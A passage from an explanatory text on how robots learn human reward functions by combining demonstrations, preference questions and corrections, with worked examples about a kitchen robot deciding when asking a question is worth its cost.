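A cautious robot still needs to find out what the person wants. DemPref, by Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, uses demonstrations to form a rough belief and then asks the person to choose between pairs of trajectories. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, extended the method. The belief after the demonstrations is:

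b(w) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w · Φ)

Φ is the sum of the feature totals in the demonstrations, and a small β keeps the belief broad. In the extended version, each question is chosen to maximise:

value = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is how unsure the robot is about the answer, and the second is how unsure the person would be. A good question is therefore one that the person finds easy but whose answer the robot can't predict.

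Suppose the robot gives even odds on whether the owner minds cups passing over the laptop, and the owner would answer correctly 95% of the time. Asking the owner to choose between a detour and a crossing gives 0.71 bits of information, which is the robot's 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer minus 0.29 bits for the owner's possible error. Asking about two detours that differ by a millimetre gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits, since the owner would be guessing. The earlier version scored questions only by how evenly balanced the answers were, so a choice between two identical trajectories got a perfect score. People found the new formula's questions easier to answer, both in simulated tasks (15 people) and with a real robot arm (12 people).

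In the 2019 study, 15 people taught a robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person trained it with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 questions, and with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, using five demonstrations. They rated the DemPref robot better at the task and preferred DemPref as a system (p = 0.02 for both). The robot that learned only from demonstrations often gave so much weight to avoiding the block that it didn't try to reach the goal. But people didn't find DemPref easier to use. Each question took about 45 seconds to generate, so each person waited about 11 minutes in total.

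In simulation, 10 questions after one demonstration taught the robot as much as 20 to 35 questions without a demonstration. But on the arm task, which is hard to demonstrate well, the robot learned more slowly after three demonstrations than after one, because the three demonstrations made it confident in the wrong reward.

A similar problem arises if the kitchen robot has seen only three crossings. If it counts each one as multiplying the odds that the owner doesn't mind by 5, the odds rise from even to 125 to 1. An answer that the owner does mind, if it is 95% reliable, divides those odds by 19, so the robot needs two such answers to conclude that the owner probably minds. If each crossing multiplies the odds by only 1.5, they reach just 3.4 to 1 and one answer is enough.

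Bıyık and colleagues prove that using demonstrations before questions yields at least as much information as the reverse, because the robot can aim its questions at what the demonstrations left open. If recordings already exist, the robot should therefore use them first. However, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* finds that comparisons teach more than demonstrations when people act very noisily, even if they are equally noisy at both, so asking a clumsy demonstrator for more demonstrations may be less useful than asking a question.

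### Asking about what the demonstrations taught badly

DemPref multiplies the likelihoods of the demonstrations and the answers, so it inherits the problem of the Alice example. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, reduce this problem by discarding part of the evidence from the demonstrations. Their robot sorts the features into three groups:

- For features that the demonstrators handled reliably, it keeps what the demonstrations imply.
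- For features they handled poorly, it forgets what the demonstrations imply, so that only the answers count.
- For features that a language model judges irrelevant to the task, it assumes a weight near zero.

The robot then asks mostly about the poorly taught features. It also tells the person what to look at, such as the distance between the cup and someone standing nearby.

In two simulated arm tasks, this method beat the standard way of asking by up to 30.8%, and the gains were largest after few questions. In a user study, the new starting belief and the explanations each helped significantly and worked better together. The sorting relies on how much the demonstrations vary, so it probably can't detect a mistake that every demonstrator makes.

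*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) adds physical corrections to demonstrations and preferences. Its method trains a neural network to score what the person did higher than slightly altered versions of it, so nobody has to list the features in advance. In simulation, the tasks included carrying coffee to a goal without passing over a laptop. With six interactions in total, the method did better with two of each kind of feedback than with only one or two kinds, and about as well as a method that already knew the relevant features. When 15 people taught a real robot arm, the method beat all three alternatives at keeping the arm away from the user and two of the three on the other tasks.

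Mehta and Losey also report that methods with a fixed list of features perform poorly when someone teaches a task the list doesn't cover. Asking more questions won't fix this, because a robot that lacks the relevant feature will misinterpret the answers, as the robot with a fixed β misinterpreted people's pushes.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) extends the combination to six kinds of feedback, including ratings and descriptions of good behaviour. Adding sources helps most when they leave different things uncertain. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that two such sources together narrow down the reward more than either does alone. It also notes that most kinds of data leave similar gaps if they all come from one environment. The owner's answer about a kitchen where the laptop is in a different place may therefore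 be more useful than another answer about the usual kitchen.

These studies are small and cover single tasks. None of the studies on demonstrations and questions gave the robot a written goal that the demonstrations contradicted, so there is little direct evidence about how well asking questions resolves the conflict between Alice's words and her choices.

### What asking and waiting cost

Questions take time, and *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) cites work showing that difficult ones frustrate people. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from the value of each question and stop asking when no question's value exceeds its penalty. If the robot is already 90% sure that the owner minds about the laptop, the question about detours and crossings has a value of only 0.30 bits, compared with 0.71 at even odds. With a penalty of 0.4 bits, the robot would ask at even odds but not at 90%.

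The information a question provides, measured in bits, doesn't reflect how harmful a mistake would be. A 10% chance of ruining a laptop matters more than a 50% chance of choosing the wrong cup. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) instead proposes choosing questions by their effect on behaviour in the setting where the robot will work. In a simulated test with a robot arm that feeds a patient, this method learned the reward better than choosing questions by information alone.

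A simple rule is that the learner should ask whenever the probability of a mistake times its cost is greater than the cost of the question. If the owner's time is again worth $18 an hour, a ten-second question costs 5 cents. If the robot puts a cup on the shelf and the owner wanted it on the counter, moving it takes 30 seconds, or 15 cents. For a single cup, the question is worth asking only if the chance of being wrong is above one in three. If one answer covers 300 cups, that threshold falls to about one in 900. If the robot is about to throw away a chipped cup worth $20 to its owner, the threshold is one in 400.

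Sometimes the robot doesn't need to know which signal is wrong. If it is unsure whether the laptop rule still applies, a detour is acceptable either way. The detour adds four seconds, at a cost of 2 cents, which is less than the cost of asking.

Waiting also has drawbacks, and the rule that protects options can give them too little weight. Suppose the robot has made dough, and each moment of delay reduces the value of the finished dish by 2%, as in the cooking experiments. With λ = 1, the robot bakes only once it is 98% sure that Alice wants cake. With λ = 0.1, the threshold is about 83%. If the robot is below its threshold and nobody answers its questions, it will never bake anything. Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that a household robot shouldn't have to learn how its owner wants the walls painted before it bakes a cake.

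Doing nothing can also close off options. If a pan of milk is about to boil over, waiting will spoil the milk, which is a bad outcome under every reward the robot considers. Taking the pan off the heat has no impact penalty, because the formula counts only losses compared with waiting, so the robot should do it immediately, even if it doesn't know what the milk is for.
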